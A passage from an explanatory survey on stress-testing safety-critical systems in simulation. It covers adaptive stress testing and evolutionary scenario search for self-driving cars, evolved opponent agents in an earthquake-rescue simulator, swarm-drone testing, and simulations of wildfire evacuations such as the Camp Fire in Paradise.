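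The network's advantage in computation is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that tree search did, but they multiplied the average for one tree search by 100 to represent the searches needed for confidence in the result. Even on that basis, the network used 43 per cent as many steps when the single pedestrian started 4 metres away, or 43 times as many as one tree search. That crash was easy to find because a pedestrian who kept walking would be hit. Training a network seems worthwhile when failures are hard to reach.

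The network also had to read the simulator's internal state and be trained separately for each starting arrangement. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both restrictions with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of what has happened. This network receives the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance, so it does not need the simulator's internal state. Each training run began with random positions and speeds, with the car between about 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk. For an evacuation adviser, the same design would let one network cover a range of ignition points.

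### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The car was to blame when the pedestrian started 4 metres away. It did not monitor the area beyond the kerb, so it had too little time to brake, and Koren and colleagues suggest widening its view. In the other two arrangements, they blame the pedestrian for turning towards the car. Those crashes give no reason to change the car, but the search returned them because the tester had defined any collision as a failure.

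Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed that definition using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. If everyone followed the rules there would be no collisions, so after a collision the rules identify who broke them. They rest on safe distances. For a car travelling at speed $v$ towards someone who is not moving along the road, the safe distance is

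$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b},$$

where $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration allowed during that time, and $b$ is the braking that the rules then require. There is a similar distance for sideways movement. Once both distances are too short, a car that fails to respond as the rules require is behaving improperly.

The new failure event contains only collisions in which the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. For runs outside this event, the fraction of improper steps replaces the distance to the pedestrian as the guide for the search. (The printed formula subtracts the fraction, which would reward good driving. The stated purpose requires adding it.)

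To test the change, Corso and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each of two trained networks. With the ordinary reward, the most common crashes were not the car's fault. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it slowed down. With the fault term, every crash involved some improper driving, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. An engineer can learn from this crash how much sensor error the car can tolerate.

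The result depends on the numbers used in the rules. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly. At 25 miles per hour, with their values for acceleration and braking, the safe distance is about 9 metres. With a response time of one second, it would be about 22 metres, and the same crash might be classified differently.

Fault also differs slightly from avoidability. A car that obeyed every rule might still have been able to avoid the crash by swerving. Another car might be at fault for braking too gently, even though hard braking would not have prevented the crash because the pedestrian was also breaking the rules. Other researchers have therefore tried to test avoidability more directly, at different stages of the search.

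Before the search starts, a tester can discard scenes in which the car could not avoid a crash. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) drops scenes in which the tested car never exceeds one metre per second, because a stationary car is easy to hit and cannot escape. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a study that allowed only rear-end collisions caused by the tested car, so there was no need to decide who was at fault. Such limits are easy to apply, but they also exclude every failure that doesn't fit them.

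A constraint can limit the search to scenarios in which the tested car could avoid a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on recorded data to estimate the region from which the car could still do so, and restricts the other vehicles to behaviour that keeps it there. If the estimate is wrong, the search may still produce unavoidable collisions.

After the search, the tester can sort the crashes by how avoidable they were. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) separates avoidable from unavoidable accidents at busy simulated intersections, looking especially for defects specific to one planning program. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) grades scenarios by how narrow the escape path is and how quickly the car must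 react. A grade is more useful than a yes-or-no label because a crash that only a perfect driver could have avoided is a weaker reason to redesign the car.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, wrote a definition simple enough for a program to check. They look at the last two seconds before a collision and call it avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance,

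$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 \text{ metres},$$

with $v$ in metres per second. By this test, 60 per cent of the crashes their method found were avoidable, the highest share among the methods they compared. The figure was 40 per cent under one policy for the tested car's speed and 80 per cent under another.

Even those shares may be too high. Taken literally, the definition counts a crash as avoidable if the road was clear a second before another vehicle cut in, even though the car had no reason to brake at that point. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the measure weak evidence that a crash exposes a fault that could be fixed.

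### The same crash again and again

As in the flight-plan tests, the search kept returning to failures it had already found. Corso and colleagues searched for 25 failures in a crosswalk test with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, the leading car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

Their remedy rewards a new failure for differing from earlier ones. The program divides each path $\tau$ into $n$ segments, replaces each segment with its central point $c^i$, and averages the distances between matching points:

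$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert.$$

A failing run previously received no reward at the end, but now receives a bonus proportional to its average distance from the failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, 15 of the 25 failures still involved pedestrians approaching the car. In another four, the leading car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car followed too closely. These last two kinds of failure, which the search had not found with the ordinary reward, may indicate faults in the driving software.

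With the bonus, the search may accept less likely disturbances for the sake of novelty, so it no longer looks only for the most likely failure. Distance between paths is also a crude measure of whether failures have different causes, since a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car from many directions. The fault term would exclude those cases, but Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to later work.

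Another remedy is to search first for conflicts, hazardous situations that have not yet become collisions. A search guided only by closeness to collision tends to miss hazards that start further away. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds conflicts and then alters them until a collision occurs. On Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, it found up to 12 distinct types of collision in one run, twice as many as the other methods in the comparison.

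Repetition also makes raw counts of failures misleading. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to test Apollo's planning software and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests. Sorting them by the software's internal messages and the simulator's records left 156 distinct cases, which manual analysis reduced to 15 root causes. The most common, a failure to complete a turn at an intersection, accounted for 88 of the 520 behaviours. Only two were collisions with a stopped vehicle, but they exposed a serious fault. The car detected the vehicle in time to stop, but the software that smooths the ride prevented it from braking at full strength.

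Knowing the causes also allowed Kim and colleagues to patch four of them, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. One problem arose because the lanes were 3.88 metres apart and the software accepted at most 3.8, so the car could not change lanes and did not tell the driver. In a separate nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct bugs, 40 per cent of the number their full method found, and no new ones after the third hour.

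### Evolving whole scenarios

Reinforcement learning builds a failure one disturbance at a time, whereas evolutionary search works on complete scenarios. *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) presents an evolutionary search program called AmbieGen. In one test, the program looks for roads on which lane-keeping software lets the car leave its lane.

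AmbieGen first encodes a road as a table with one column per segment. Each column records the segment's type (straight, left turn or right turn), the length of a straight segment (5 to 50 metres) and the angle of a turn (5 to 85 degrees). AmbieGen then generates an initial population of roads at random, with probabilities that make long straight stretches unlikely, because those rarely cause trouble.

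It then gives each road a fitness, the score that evolution tries to raise. The fitness is the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane, so a higher fitness means a smaller failure margin. Running every road in the full driving simulator would take too long, so a surrogate model estimates this distance using a few equations for the car's movement. Its predicted path was, on average, almost 14 metres from the simulator's at the point where they differed most. This error is large for a road a few metres wide, but the surrogate only has to pick out roads worth testing in full.

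The program chooses each parent by picking two roads at random and keeping the better one. Crossover then cuts two parents at the same position and swaps everything after the cut. Suppose one road is *straight 15 m, right 60°, left 75°, straight 5 m* and the other is *left 30°, straight 40 m, right 20°*. Cutting after the second segment produces *straight 15 m, right 60°, right 20°* and *left 30°, straight 40 m, left 75°, straight 5 m*. If the car fails at sharp turns after long straights, crossover can create that combination from one parent with a sharp turn and another with a long straight.

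Mutation makes smaller changes, such as exchanging the attributes of two segments, changing one attribute from 75° to 85°, or shuffling attributes among several segments. Either operation can produce an impossible road, so AmbieGen gives zero fitness to any road that turns too sharply, crosses itself or leaves the 200-by-200-metre map. A second score, for how much a road differs from its parent, discourages near copies. AmbieGen then pools parents and offspring, keeps the best and repeats the process.

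Humeniuk and colleagues compared AmbieGen with random search and with Frenetic, the best performer in a 2021 competition for such tools. They ran the chosen roads in the full simulator and counted a failure when more than 85 per cent of the car was outside its lane. The figures are averages over 30 runs of two hours each.

| Method | Failures | Roads generated | Valid roads | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
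| AmbieGen | 14 | 150 | 137.8 | 92% |
| Frenetic | 14 | 190.3 | 136.5 | 72% |
| Random search | 8 | 86.5 | 65.3 | 75% |

AmbieGen wasted far fewer tests on impossible roads than Frenetic, but found no more failures. It led random search overall, but random search did slightly better per valid road, with failures on about 12 per cent against AmbieGen's 10. The random version also used the surrogate, returning the single best of about 5,000 roads, while AmbieGen returned about seven good roads for the same effort. Evolution helped here mainly by producing a larger number of promising tests. The failures AmbieGen found were no more varied than those found by the other methods.

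A version of AmbieGen that used the full simulator to guide evolution found fewer failures in the two hours. This supports using surrogates for slow simulators, although about nine in ten of the valid roads AmbieGen selected were harmless in the full simulator.

### Setting danger and naturalness separately

Valid scenarios can still be strange. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier searches that produced vehicles spinning on the spot or making physically impossible turns to hit the tested car. *RCG* (2025) attributes such behaviour to methods that optimise too aggressively for closeness to collision. Most methods penalise unnatural driving, but the tester has to set the penalty's weight in advance and retrain the generator to change it.

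Nie and colleagues first separate what is impossible from what is merely odd. Their generator learns from pairs of possible paths for another vehicle. Any path that stays on the permitted road beats any path that does not, however dangerous the latter is. Between two permitted paths, the winner depends on danger and naturalness. They train two copies of the network, one that favours danger and one that favours naturalness, and then blend the networks' internal weights $\theta$:

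$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{natural}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{dangerous}}.$$

The tester can move $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 at any time without further training. Averaging two neural networks does not necessarily produce sensible driving, but Nie and colleagues argue that it works here because both copies started from the same trained network and remain close to it.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, instead search the parameters of a scenario, such as the moment when a vehicle cuts in. They score risk $R(x)$ from the number of collisions and the shortest time to collision. For naturalness $N(x)$, they train a model on recorded traffic to estimate how likely the parameters are. With both scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the search in effect maximises

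$$R(x)^{\omega^2} + N(x)^{(1-\omega)^2}.$$

At $\omega = 0$ the first term is always 1, so only naturalness affects the choice, and at $\omega = 1$ only risk does. Across five driving programs and six kinds of scenario, the share of tests that ended in an accident rose from 7 per cent at $\omega = 0$ to 29 per cent at 0.5 and 42 per cent at 1.

In tests of Apollo, Yan and colleagues sorted collisions by the vehicles' relative position and speed. The riskiest scenarios produced more collisions than the most natural ones, but both groups had 15 types. Two of the types in the most natural scenarios never appeared in the riskiest ones, so a tester who always looks for maximum danger can miss failures that happen in fairly ordinary traffic.

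The setting can also change which program looks safer. On a combined score out of 100, Apollo received 85 and a simple rule-based driver 62. On the most natural scenarios alone, the simple driver came out slightly ahead, 86 to 84. Yan and colleagues regard the second comparison as misleading, but the combined score also depends on their choice of weights, which gives nearly four-fifths to scenarios at $\omega = 0.5$ and almost none to the extremes. The two programs also ran in different simulators, which weakens any direct comparison. Yan and colleagues suggest reporting the score at each setting, which would let a buyer look at the conditions that matter locally.

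Both methods score danger and naturalness separately, but the tester controls only the balance between them. If no natural scenario makes the tool fail, changing that balance cannot produce one that does.

### From roads to disasters

Much of this transfers to an evacuation adviser with little change. Evolutionary search can encode a fire as a table with one column per hour, listing the wind, the closed roads and the state of the phone network. Crossover could then join one fire's dry, windy morning to another's afternoon with a closed bridge. The validity rules need expert knowledge rather than large amounts of data. In another AmbieGen test, on a heating controller, the scheduled temperature could not jump by five degrees or more between consecutive periods. Similar rules could limit how fast the wind changes direction or keep a burned bridge closed.

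Sorting failures by cause also works for emergency decision tools, provided the agency can see more than the tool's final advice. Kim and colleagues relied on Apollo's internal messages to do this. An agency that buys a closed product may need to require such records in the contract, or it could end up with hundreds of failed evacuations and no way to tell how many faults caused them.

Learning what is natural will be much harder for disasters than for traffic. Yan and colleagues could use recorded paths of vehicles on highways and at intersections and roundabouts, and a single busy road supplies new examples every minute. Yet even driving data contains few dangerous events. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that this scarcity limits methods that learn risky scenarios from recordings. *Learning from Risk* (2025)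 notes that such methods struggle to produce critical events absent from the data.

The imbalance is far worse for disasters. A model trained on all the days in a county's records would rate every major fire as unnatural. The tester could instead rate how natural each part is once a disaster has begun, such as the wind given the season and the weather an hour earlier, or the traffic given an evacuation order. As with the disturbance model for AST, the weather records are much better than the records of how people behave. The links between the parts, such as how smoke affects both driving and phone masts, would be the least certain.

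The other difficulty is defining fault. On the road, fault has a legal meaning because traffic law sets out who must give way, and even a formal model such as RSS can build on shared expectations about braking and distance. No such rules apply to a flood. If water covers the only road out ten minutes after the first warning, no other party is to blame, and the adviser may have done nothing wrong. The tester therefore has to look for avoidable failures rather than fault, by running the same flood again with different advice.

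Hindsight can make those extra runs misleading. The car tests look back two seconds, but an evacuation may depend on a decision made six hours earlier. In almost any flood, ordering everyone out at dawn would have saved them, even if nothing at dawn suggested danger. A simple rule is therefore a fair baseline only if it relies on information available to the adviser at the time, such as the river gauge reading. The tester should also run that rule on ordinary rainy days to count how often it would order an unnecessary evacuation.

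## Simulated earthquake rescue: evolving agents that expose a team's weaknesses

A rescue team that works well alone may fail at a disaster site, where other agencies, foreign crews, volunteers and residents can help or get in the way. Kidney and Denzinger (2006), in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, searched for such failures in a simulated earthquake. MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which several programs, called agents, act in the same environment. Emergent behaviour is what the group does as a whole, which can be hard to predict from how each agent behaves.

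The system under test was a team of rescue agents that students wrote for a university course. The disturbances were the actions of a second team, which an evolutionary search produced to either help or hinder the students' agents.

### The simulated city

The simulator, ARES 2, is a later version of the Agent Rescue Emergency Simulator. Bergen, Denzinger and Kidney describe the original in *Teaching Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems with the help of the ARES System*. The city is a grid, and each ordinary square holds a stack of rubble and survivors. Agents can remove a piece of rubble only if enough of them dig on its square in the same round. Once a survivor is on top, a single agent can complete the rescue. Survivors weaken every round and eventually die. Agents start with a distorted map, see only their own square and its neighbours accurately, and use up energy as they work.

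ARES 2 lets several teams work in the same city. In this experiment, if two teams took part in a rescue, both got the points. No action lets one agent injure another, so a hostile team can only do damage indirectly, for example by standing on a square where the other team expects help and then not digging.

### How the search built a second team

Each test had two student agents and two evolved ones, and lasted 50 rounds. Each individual in the evolving population was a plan for the evolved team, with a list of 50 actions for each agent. The evolved agents followed their lists whatever happened around them. They sent no messages, because the search had already coordinated their actions.

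For a team of opponents, the search tried to minimise

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{50} S_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the number of survivors for whom the students' team had received points by the end of round $i$. Adding up the score after every round makes early rescues count more. A rescue in round 10 adds 41 to the total and one in round 45 adds only 6, so the search would prefer a run with six rescues in round 45 to a run with one in round 10. That rewards opponents for causing delay, which is reasonable when survivors are weakening, but it does not always lead to the lowest final score. For a team of helpers, the search rewarded a high score for the students' team and also rewarded staying close to its agents, so that the helpers would be on hand to dig.

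The search created new plans by crossover and mutation, as AmbieGen did with roads. Half of its operators cut or changed a plan at a random round. The other half, the targeted operators, used the record of the run to select the round. If the students' team first scored in round 18, for example, a targeted mutation would change what the opponents did just before that, to try to prevent the rescue.

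This is less efficient than it sounds, because an opponent on the far side of the city can do nothing useful one round before a rescue. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior* (Denzinger and Kidney, 2006), found that fairly standard genetic operators were enough to expose the unwanted behaviour.

Each search could test only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. Every agent had one second of computing time per round, so one simulated rescue took about 200 seconds. Kidney and Denzinger therefore used a population of only seven plans and ten generations. Each search took about five hours, enough for about 90 simulated rescues. Even if each agent had only five actions to choose from, the pair would have $5^{100}$, or roughly $10^{70}$, possible plans.

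### The scores in six worlds

Kidney and Denzinger designed three worlds to test particular aspects of teamwork and had ARES 2 generate three more at random, each with 99 survivors. The table shows how many survivors the students' team received points for. When two copies of the team worked in the same world, it shows the better copy's score.

| World | Alone | With evolved opponents | With a second copy of itself | With evolved helpers |
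|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spec1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Spec2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Spec3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Rand1 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Rand2 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Rand3 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 16 |

Of the nine survivors in Spec3, two were in the open, six were under rubble that two agents could move, and one was under rubble that needed three. Two agents without help could therefore save at most eight, and the students' team saved eight. In Spec1 it also saved as many as two agents could, six out of eight. An instructor who tested the team alone in these two worlds would have given it full marks, but with opponents present it scored 1 in Spec3 and 2 in Spec1.

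In the random worlds, the opponents cut the solo score by 29 to 45 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in Spec3. Kidney and Denzinger think the random worlds gave the students' agents too many opportunities for the opponents to block them all.

Much of even that smaller drop may not be due to hostility. In each random world, the team scored three points fewer when it shared the city with a copy of itself, which was presumably also trying to rescue people. The evolved opponents lowered the score by only one or two points more. The damage they did is therefore better measured against the team's score alongside a second ordinary team than against its score alone. By that measure, the opponents did little damage in the random worlds but still a great deal in Spec1, where they cut the score from 5 to 2, and Spec3, where they cut it from 6 to 1.

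Each score with helpers or opponents comes from a single search, so differences of a point or two may be luck. The true worst score could also be lower than any the search found. Kidney and Denzinger did not compare the evolved opponents with opponents whose actions were chosen at random, so the table can't show how much evolution contributed.

### Agents that stopped working

Watching the runs gave better evidence that the students' agents were badly designed than their low scores did, because a good team would also score less if others reached the survivors first. In most of the worlds, the students' agents noticed that the newcomers were not cooperating and planned without them, but in Spec1 and Spec3 they did not. There, when an opponent came near, they didn't even try to dig out survivors they could have reached without help. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had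 the energy and time to rescue more people.

This failure is avoidable, because continuing to dig would have saved more survivors in the same scenario. The search only pushed the score down, without a definition of the fault, and people then recognised it. To find more cases automatically, a tester could now define a failure event in which an agent with enough energy does nothing for five rounds while there is a survivor it could rescue.

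The experiment also shows that a tester can be much simpler than the software it tests. A fixed list of actions was enough for each pair of opponents because they had to cause trouble in only one city, while the students' agents had to cope with any city and any partner. Kidney and Denzinger consider this very promising because the complexity of modern software is a major obstacle to testing it.

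Fixed lists also help testers find out whether a failure was avoidable. Because the opponents do not react, they do exactly the same things against any team. A tester can therefore replay them against a simple team that ignores strangers and digs at the nearest suitable square. If that team saves more people, the original team's decisions are at fault. However, the opponents' success may depend on precise timing. If the students' agents took one step in a different direction early on, the rest of the list might be harmless. It would be worth repeating each test with small changes to the starting positions to see whether the team still fails.

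Little else about the result carries over directly to real rescues. Bergen and colleagues built ARES to teach beginners about cooperation, and deliberately simplified disasters into something like a game. Kidney and Denzinger contrast it with the RoboCupRescue simulator, whose developers aimed for more realism, and they tested one team of student agents. They also let the opponents take any action the simulator allowed, however senseless or unrealistic, so their search had no equivalent of the disturbance models used for aircraft and cars.

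### Who the opponents could stand for

Real rescuers also face people who hinder them, mostly unintentionally. *La avalancha de voluntarios en Venezuela ralentiza las labores de rescate* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that after two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, the authorities restricted access to the worst-hit area because so many volunteers and so much aid had arrived that they were obstructing rescue. *Spotless uniforms, stalled cranes* (Garcia Cano, 2026) reports ambulances stuck in miles-long traffic jams and survivors asking who was in charge. Some obstruction may have been deliberate. In *Chilean rescuers allege military harassment in Venezuela's quake zone* (MercoPress, 2026), the leader of a Chilean team alleges that soldiers harassed it during searches, though the authorities had not commented.

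Residents told Garcia Cano that people in Venezuelan uniforms stood watching while civilians and foreign crews searched the rubble. This is the closest parallel to the ARES 2 opponents, and an agent that stands on a square without digging is a fair model of it. A dispatch program that counts everyone at a site as available labour could send too few diggers there, or wait for help that never comes.

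The same disaster also gives a reason not to design a tool that ignores outsiders. Many residents credited most of the rescues to fellow Venezuelans and foreign teams. In Spec2, the students' team saved twice as many people with helpers as it did alone, and a patch that made it disregard strangers would lose that gain. So the helper runs are also useful, because they show whether a team can use assistance. Evolved helpers raised the score in every world, but they had learned to dig exactly when the students' agents expected them to. With an ordinary second team, the score fell in five of the six worlds.

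To make the opponents realistic, a tester could let the search set only when volunteers arrive, how many come and where they park. The volunteers would then head for visible damage and dig, without following anyone's plan, so the search could not make them stand still for 50 rounds. Kidney and Denzinger's method also allows bystanders, agents that belong to neither side and that the search does not control, although this experiment used none. A tester could use them to represent a neighbouring fire service with its own known procedures. The main difficulty would be finding data on how volunteers behave, as it is with households that ignore evacuation orders.

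### Later tests with interfering agents

Denzinger's *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems* lists later uses of the method on computer games, harbour security policies and wireless networks. Other researchers have since tested search-and-rescue robots in similar ways. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues flew outside drones near simulated swarms running four control programs, three of them for search or rescue. They counted a mission as failed if it took more than about twice its usual time or if a swarm drone hit another drone or an obstacle. Unlike the ARES 2 opponents, the outside drones had limits. They could not ram the swarm or simply block its target, so the search had to find weaknesses in how the swarm reacted to others.

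The search produced 4,684 failed runs and found on average about 26 per cent more failures than a random version in the same time. The failed runs came down to 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes, and the programs' developers confirmed all 42. One fault closely resembles the frozen rescue agents of ARES 2. A program that coordinates drones in a search could assign a task to a drone that had already crashed, and then wait indefinitely for it to finish. About ten lines of new code fixed this. In another program, two repairs that each worked alone interfered with each other. One made the swarm wait for slower drones and the other made drones avoid obstacles more strongly, so together they often left the swarm stuck until Jung and colleagues retuned them. Fixes for teamwork therefore need to be tested together. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a further improvement of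 about 18 per cent in effectiveness over earlier methods, achieved by measuring how close the whole swarm is to breaking rules on spacing, speed and progress.

An opponent can also learn to react during the search. In *AdverSAR* (Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), two cooperating robots looked for missing targets on a simulated 20-by-20 grid. Without interference, they took 1,625 steps on average. When a trained adversary replaced a third teammate, the remaining two failed to find the targets within 18,000 steps. But this pair had trained with the third robot, which used to cover the side of the map where the targets were, so its absence may explain most of the failure. Removing the third robot without adding an adversary would have shown whether it does. The second copy of the students' team provides a similar control in ARES 2.

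Rahman and colleagues then trained robots alongside an adversary and rewarded them for exploring new ground, and the search time fell to 290 steps. Training with an adversary was not enough by itself, because robots rewarded mainly for finding targets still failed to finish the search within the limit.

Teams can also fail without interference. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most tests of learned teams disturb what the agents see or do, and so neglect faults in the cooperation itself. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict about the same result from the same situation, so the paper's method compares the agents' predictions at the start and runs the simulation only if the predictions differ strongly. A survey passage in *FairTest* (2026) calls a recent program, MASTest, the only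 testing method designed specifically for multi-agent systems, but this overlooks the ARES 2 work of twenty years earlier.

In a game where one agent must guide another to a landmark, this filter combined with a genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing needed 25,000 runs to find 1,250. A failure meant a reward about as low as the worst 5 per cent of random runs. The filter helped little in a coin-collecting game when the agents had trained separately, because the starting position hardly affected the result. With simulations as slow as those in ARES 2, skipping four runs out of five would save hours. But the filter needs access to each agent's predicted reward, so it would not work on a team that follows hand-written rules, or on a commercial product that outputs only its decisions.

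## Wildfire evacuation: when residents have less time than they need

On 8 November 2018, the Camp Fire reached Paradise, a town of about 26,500 people in the hills of northern California, before most residents could leave. Maranghides, Link and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the day for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *A Case Study of the Camp Fire*. The fire started at about 6:20 in the morning. By 8:00 its embers were starting new fires in Paradise, and the main front arrived 40 minutes later. The Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings in the area.

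Paradise had prepared for fire more carefully than most towns. Its plan divided the town into 14 zones so that officials could evacuate a few at a time and keep traffic moving. In a 2016 drill, officials practised making Skyway, the main road out, one-way. But evacuating by zone helps only if the fire threatens just part of the town. According to NIST's *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, 30 spot fires broke out across Paradise ahead of the main front, so everyone had to leave at once.

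Nobody in the town government knew how long it would take to evacuate all of Paradise. The emergency manager had estimated that the roads could clear four zones, less than a quarter of the population, in two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's how Paradise ignored warnings and became a deathtrap* (2018). After the fire, the newspaper used traffic simulation software to estimate that evacuating the whole town would take eight hours in good conditions, or more than five if Skyway became one-way immediately. The town engineer told the paper that the town had trained for the most probable scenarios.

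In 2005, a state fire plan named a fire driven by an east wind as the greatest risk to Paradise, but the fire chief said that planning for a firestorm like the one in 2018 would have been unrealistic. Maranghides and colleagues note that a fire had already closed three of the four roads leading south in 2008. In 2018, at least two of the four were closed at the same time for 68 per cent of the main evacuation period.

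Route Fifty's *When a Deadly Disaster Is 15 Minutes Away Or Less* (2018) reports that the mayor doubted any plan could have been better, because 26,000 people cannot fit on the roads at once. She was right about the roads, since even an order at 6:20 would have given residents only 100 minutes before the first spot fires, and they needed more than five hours to leave. But there were other ways to protect people. Firefighters and police improvised 31 temporary refuges, many in car parks, for more than 1,200 people. Only four were among the 18 sites that officials had chosen in advance. NIST's *Evacuation Scenario Considerations Assessment Planning and Execution* (2024) now suggests a network of refuges for fires that leave no safe route out. If officials had simulated a whole-town evacuation beforehand, they would have seen the need for such a network.

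### Dire scenarios

In *Toward Simulating Dire Wildfire Scenarios*, Cova, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that evacuation modellers usually start the simulated fire far enough away for everyone to escape, because a good outcome makes the model and the plan look effective. Emergency managers who use such scenarios don't have to work out what to do when residents have too little time to leave. According to the University of Utah's *Evacuating under dire wildfire scenarios*, most officials in fire-prone regions also assume that fires and residents will behave much as they did in the past.

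Cova and colleagues call a scenario *dire* if clearing an area takes longer than the time left before the fire arrives. They measure this with an index,

$$d_t = \frac{e_t}{l_t} - 1,$$

where $e_t$ is the time still needed at moment $t$ to evacuate the remaining residents and $l_t$ is the time until the fire arrives. A positive index means that there is too little time. From the Los Angeles Times' estimate of five hours, the index for Paradise was about 2 when the fire started, since residents needed three times as long as they had.

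The index can change quickly. In one of the paper's examples, a fire is two miles from a community at 1:00 p.m. and moving towards it at one mile an hour. Residents have two hours and need an hour and a half to evacuate, so the index is −0.25. At 1:30 a gusting wind triples the fire's speed. Residents need another hour but have only half an hour, so the index rises to 1.

To build such scenarios, Cova and colleagues list factors that can go wrong, including the ignition point, the fire's speed, officials' decisions, warnings, public response, residents' mobility and traffic. Each can be no obstacle, a minor one or a major one. Even a distant fire can become dire if officials hesitate, warnings fail and traffic jams form. Seven factors with three levels each give $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, not counting details such as which road is blocked. Testers can use the framework to decide what to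 vary, but it offers no method for finding the combinations that make a particular tool fail.

It also warns about how failure is defined, because residents still on the road when the fire arrives are not necessarily trapped. Many people in recent fires have driven safely through burning areas. Simulations also leave out improvisation and help from strangers. In Paradise, one man used a bulldozer to clear abandoned cars that were blocking traffic. The number of vehicles still on the road when the fire arrives therefore indicates how dangerous a scenario is, but not how many people would die.

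The index treats both times as known, although both are uncertain. Kalogeropoulos instead gives each a probability distribution and calculates a safety factor from the two. The factor falls as officials delay the evacuation, and the risk of a dire evacuation grows when it drops below 1.

### Simulated evacuations of Paradise and Mill Valley

In *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas*, Chen, Shafi and Chen (2020) simulated the evacuation of Paradise and of Mill Valley, a Californian town in a narrow valley with a high risk of wildfire. They used SUMO, a free traffic simulator that models every car separately, with 23,635 cars in Paradise and 12,212 in Mill Valley. They varied how close together in time residents left, what share of the cars residents took, and whether drivers kept to the shortest route or switched to faster ones. They also tested contraflow, in which inbound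 lanes carry outbound traffic, and closed an important exit route at different times.

| Average trip out of town | Paradise | Mill Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, normal traffic rules | 106 min | 74 min |
| Drivers switch to faster routes | 44 min | 63 min |
| Faster routes and contraflow | 15 min | 16 min |
| The same, with an exit closed from the start | 24 min | 25 min |
| The same, with an exit closed at the worst time tested | 28 min | 40 min |

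Closing an exit in the middle of the evacuation did more harm than closing it at the start. The worst time to close one was three hours in for Paradise, when most people were leaving, and four hours in for Mill Valley. By then, many drivers were already heading for that exit and had trouble turning back. A tester who tried only closures from the start would have underestimated the danger, especially in Mill Valley.

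The effect of one factor also depended on the others. Halving the number of cars cut the average trip from 35 minutes to 16 when almost everyone in Paradise left at about the same time, but only by two or three minutes when departures were more spread out. Varying one factor at a time can miss such effects. Chen and colleagues chose their 14 sets of scenarios by hand and left a fuller study of road closures to future work.

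Their simulator would need changes before a failure search could rely on it. It doesn't model the fire, so it can't show whether anyone is caught in it. If a car waits at the front of a junction for more than five minutes, SUMO removes it and puts it back further along its route, so permanent gridlock cannot form. In the real evacuation, drivers abandoned more than 230 vehicles on the main roads out. Some bottlenecks were over 15 km from Paradise, outside the area Chen and colleagues modelled. The simulator is also slow, taking 15 minutes to an hour per run on a single processor core.

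Other researchers have modeled traffic and fire together. *When to evacuate residents during a wildfire* (2018) describes work by Dapeng Li, one of Cova's co-authors, that predicts when a fire will arrive and how long residents need to leave. *WUI-NITY4* presents a free tool that includes SUMO and calculates trigger boundaries, lines on a map that mark where a fire's advance should prompt officials to order an evacuation. According to the review *Evacuation Simulation under Threat of Wildfire*, authorities increasingly use simulations to decide when to start an evacuation, though this is not yet standard practice.

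### NASA's tests of wildfire response

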